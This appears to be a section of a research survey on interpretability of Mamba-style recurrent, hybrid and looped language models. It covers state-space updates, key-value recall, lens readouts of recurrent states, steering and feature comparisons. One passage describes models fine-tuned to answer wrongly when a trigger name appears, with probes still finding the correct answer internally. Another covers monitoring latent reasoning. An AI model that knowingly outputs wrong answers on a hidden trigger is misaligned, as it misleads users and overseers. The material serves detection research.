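A fixed-size state can lose details, so many current models are hybrids that combine recurrent and attention layers. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the Nemotron 3 models use mostly recurrent Mamba-2 layers, with a few attention layers that can pass information accurately between any two positions. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) presents two newer hybrids, with 120 billion and 30 billion parameters. The larger one can handle a million tokens. Other hybrids include Falcon-H1 and Zamba2, cited in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), and Olmo Hybrid, cited in *HydraHead* (2026).

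### The linear update

Mamba is a state-space model. Each of its recurrent layers updates its state by the rule

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

where xₜ is the layer's input at step t. The layer computes Aₜ and Bₜ from that input, along with a third set of values, Cₜ, that turns the state into an output. Starting from zero, three steps give

h₃ = A₃A₂B₁x₁ + A₃B₂x₂ + B₃x₃

This resembles the gated weighted sum in an LSTM, but here the coefficients don't depend on the layer's previous state, and no non-linear function acts on that state. In the one-unit tanh network, the same small change to the state could have thirty times more effect after one input sequence than after another. In a Mamba layer with given inputs, a change to hₜ₋₁ always changes hₜ by Aₜ times that amount. An analyst who records the layer's inputs can therefore calculate exactly what each one contributes to the state. Linearity also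 speeds up training, because a computer can combine the steps for different stretches of text in parallel.

In the original Mamba, a single step size, Δ, controls both forgetting and writing. For a coordinate with a decay rate of 1, A is e^(−Δ), and B is proportional to Δ. A step size of 0.01 keeps 99 per cent of the old value, while a step size of 2 keeps 14 per cent and, other things being equal, writes 200 times as much.

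Reading the weights is still hard, because they determine only how to compute Aₜ and Bₜ, whose values differ from text to text. In the first layer, these values depend on the current token and a few before it, but in later layers they depend on inputs that already mix information from everything the model has read. A Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters has 64 layers, with non-linear steps between one recurrence and the next. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that a compressed state has no equivalent of attention weights, which give a number for each pair of tokens.

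### Methods built for transformers

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025) provided a starting point for work on these models in *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, first released in 2024. They compared Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent design, with transformers of similar size.

They first tested steering vectors. Each vector was the average difference in the model's internal values between answers that showed a behaviour and answers that didn't. On multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, steering changed the probability of the relevant answer by at most 0.15 in a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba and 0.2 in a comparable transformer. Adding a vector to the recurrent state also worked. RWKV told a story in French after they added, once before the reply, a vector made from two instructions, one to use French and one to write in English.

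They also trained a tuned lens, a linear map for each layer that estimates the model's final prediction from its intermediate values. As in transformers, the estimates improved steadily with depth.

For a third test, they fine-tuned models to answer questions wrongly when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and correctly when it contained "Alice". They then trained probes on easy Alice questions and tested whether the probes could recognise the right answers to hard Bob questions. Six kinds of probe had AUROC scores of 0.71 to 0.78 on Mamba and 0.52 to 0.75 on the transformer. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. Mamba's internal values therefore still contained information about the right answer when its output was wrong.

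The lenses and probes read the residual stream, the vector that each layer adds to and passes to the next, but not the recurrent state. Paulo and colleagues did not try to work out how the weights produced any behaviour.

### How Mamba looks up a stored pair

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, studied Mamba's weights using a simple memory task. The network reads letters (keys), each paired with a number (its value), such as A 6, B 3, C 7. When B appears again, the network has to output 3.

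They first designed a solution for a one-layer Mamba without gates, other non-linear steps or forgetting. Its state changes by simple addition, and each set of weights has a clear function.

| Weights | Function in the designed network |
|---|---|
| Embedding | Turns each symbol into a vector |
| Input projection | Makes two copies of the vector |
| Convolution | Delays one copy by a step, so that each symbol arrives together with the one before it |
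| Weights that compute B | Turn the previous symbol into an address for writing |
| Weights that compute C | Turn the current symbol into an address for reading |
| Output projection | Keeps the stored value and discards the stored key |
| Embedding, transposed | Turns the value's vector into a score for each symbol |

When the network processes the 3 in "B 3", it adds the vector for 3 to the state at the address of B. When B appears again, the network reads from that address.

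Addresses can overlap, which lets the state be much smaller than the vocabulary. Suppose the addresses are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). To read from an address, the network multiplies it with each stored address, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the products to get the strength of each retrieved item. A query for B then retrieves the 3 stored at B with strength 1, the 6 at A with strength 0 and the 7 at C with strength 0.8. The correct item, 3, is still the strongest, but the 7 adds noise. Koren and colleagues compare this to a hash table, a standard way for programs to store items at computed addresses.

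The noise leads to a formula for the probability of a correct answer when there is one query:

p ≈ Φ(√(ND / (F + N)) − √(2 ln V))

F is the number of stored pairs, V the number of symbols, D the length of a symbol's vector and N the length of an address. Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. With 1,024 symbols and 16 pairs, the formula predicts about 19 per cent accuracy if D and N are both 16, and over 99 per cent if D is 64 and N is 32. Trained linear networks closely matched the formula's predictions. ARC wants accuracy figures of this kind, but the formula uses the network's dimensions instead of its trained weights. Koren and colleagues used the best of several training runs for each size, so the formula describes what a network of that size can achieve.

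Koren and colleagues checked whether trained linear networks used the designed solution. The choice of basis is arbitrary here too, so instead of comparing individual matrices, they examined two products of the matrices that stay the same when the basis is rotated. One gives the strength of the match between a query and a stored key, and the other gives the output that a stored symbol produces. Nearly all the entries that should be zero under the design were close to zero. The remaining entries formed more complicated patterns than in the design, which they attribute to the need to tell keys from values. The state itself looked random, but the stored pairs became visible when they used the trained weights to convert it back into a table of symbols.

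This counts as reading the weights, but only for the simplified network. The evidence for the full Mamba is less direct. Small versions trained without gates, forgetting or the activation function after the convolution still solved the task perfectly. When the convolution was removed too, accuracy fell to 6 per cent, the score expected from guessing among the 16 stored values. Like the LSTM variants, each version was trained from scratch, so an ordinary Mamba may still rely on the missing parts. The full Mamba's accuracy followed the same formula after Koren and colleagues adjusted one constant, but they say this does not prove the two networks equivalent.

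When a key appeared several times with different values and the network had to output the latest, a one-layer linear network did no better than choosing among those values at random, because its additive update had summed them all at the same address. Two-layer networks could solve this version of the task, apparently by reading the old value in the first layer and writing the difference between the new and old values in the second.

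### Concepts in Mamba-2's recurrent state

Ordinary text has no list of stored pairs to check against. Wang and Reid (*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, 2026) therefore used questions that a model can answer only through an unstated intermediate concept. One asks what lies north of the US state that contains the Space Needle. The answer is Canada, and they looked for Seattle as the intermediate concept.

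A Jacobian lens estimates how small changes in a model's internal values affect its final layer by averaging derivatives over 1,000 texts. Applying the lens and then the model's output weights to an internal state ranks words by how much the state raises their likelihood. In one layer of Mamba-2, the lens ranked "Seattle" first for the recurrent state from the end of "Needle" to the end of the question. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 in every layer while the model processed the words about the northern border, then returned to first place at the end.

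The table gives results for five of the six kinds of question the researchers tested. A score of 1 means that the lens always ranked the concept first in at least one layer. For the last column, they shuffled the coordinates of the state before reading it.

| Question | Residual stream | Recurrent state | Both | Both, with state shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several steps of reasoning | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.431 |
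| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.515 |
| Correcting typing errors | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.350 |
| Word association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.117 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.092 |

The state clearly contains readable information about arithmetic and typing errors. The result for poetry is much weaker, because even a shuffled state raised the score from 0.029 to 0.092. The score uses the best rank across 63 layers, which makes a high score by chance more likely. The lens is linear, so it could miss information stored in a form like the onion code.

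The state did not always hold a concept for longer than the residual stream did. Mamba-2 correctly answered a question about the month whose birthstone is emerald, but although "May" became readable in the residual stream, it never entered the state's top 100.

Wang and Reid then tested whether they could change the model's output by replacing one concept with another in both the state and the residual stream. With a new editing method, the replacement entered Mamba-2's five most likely next words in 333 of 335 trials, compared with 114 for an older method. But the model could not necessarily reason with the new concept. If a question asks for Einstein's first name, replacing Einstein with Newton should produce "Isaac", but the new method often made models output the replacement itself. The older method produced the requested answer from Mamba-2 in 7 of 90 such trials. In the newer Mamba-3,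 the new method succeeded 16 times when the researchers edited only the state, and never when they also edited the residual stream.

They also inserted concepts into the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 hybrid, then asked about them and supplied the beginning of the reply. The model's most likely next word was the inserted one in 93 of 99 trials when they edited the recurrent state, and in none when they edited the residual stream. In Mamba-2, editing the state worked in 4 of 99 trials. These experiments show what the state contains and sometimes how to change the output, but not which weights wrote the concept into the state or used it later.

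### Bottlenecks and shared features

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, tried to improve Mamba by finding its information bottlenecks. They split each layer's weights into sparsely used components and measured how evenly the layer relied on them. In a 130-million-parameter Mamba, layer 20 stood out on this measure, and they traced much of the effect to the bias that helps set the step size Δ.

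In that layer, they selected the directions of activity that varied most with the step size. They zeroed these one at a time to measure how much next-word prediction worsened, then multiplied the more important ones by 5 and some of the others by 2. They report that this kind of steering improved seven models by an average of 8.27 per cent on six benchmarks.

The evidence for a narrow bottleneck is weak, since the selection included 668 of 768 directions. The paper reports a gain of 17.5 per cent for the small Mamba on an instruction-following test, but this conflicts with a separate comparison on the same test, where accuracy was 72.5 per cent both with and without steering. In that comparison, steering other layers or randomly chosen directions did reduce accuracy. This supports a weaker claim, that layer 20 may tolerate amplification better than its neighbours.

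Another way to study Mamba is to compare its features with a transformer's. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to break down the residual streams of a small Mamba and a small transformer. They ran both on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and matched each Mamba feature with the transformer feature that was active on the most similar set of tokens. Their measure of similarity was the number of tokens on which both features were active, divided by the number on which at least one was. With a similarity threshold of 0.35, 12,285 of Mamba's 12,288 features had a counterpart.

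The best match scored only 0.41, so the agreement is weaker than it sounds. Two unrelated features that are each active on half of all tokens would score about 0.33 by chance, since both would be active on a quarter of tokens and at least one on three quarters. Nagaraj and colleagues had no random baseline, and they acknowledge that their threshold only describes the observed range. The transformer's dictionary was also more than twice as large, which gave each Mamba feature more possible matches. The study therefore can't establish that the two models learned the same concepts.

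### Looped language models

Looped language models apply the same block of transformer layers several times before producing each token, so their state changes from pass to pass as well as from word to word. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, decoded the prediction after every pass in eight such models. In six of them, 76 to 89 per cent of the tokens in the answers were already final after the first pass. In Huginn, one of the exceptions, 90 per cent of these tokens were final only after 8 to 11 of its 16 passes. Running one of the Ouro models for six passes instead of the four used in training reduced its accuracy at predicting the next token of a prompt from 0.605 to 0.580.

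Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, looked for intermediate concepts in a larger Ouro model and in Huginn. When Ouro was asked about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, "Italy" could be read from its state in both the second and third passes, but the lens could not carry the concept from one pass to the other. They attribute this to training, which makes the state at the end of each pass resemble a word prediction, from which the next pass rebuilds the concept. In Huginn, the lens worked only across about two passes. Lenses fitted separately to different passes were almost identical, however, because every pass uses the same weights.

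Finding intermediate steps depends partly on the method used to read a model's states. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) cites an earlier study that applied Huginn's output weights directly to its states and found no intermediate values. Probes can find other information, such as whether the eventual answer will be correct. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe on the hidden states predicted this with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its next token.
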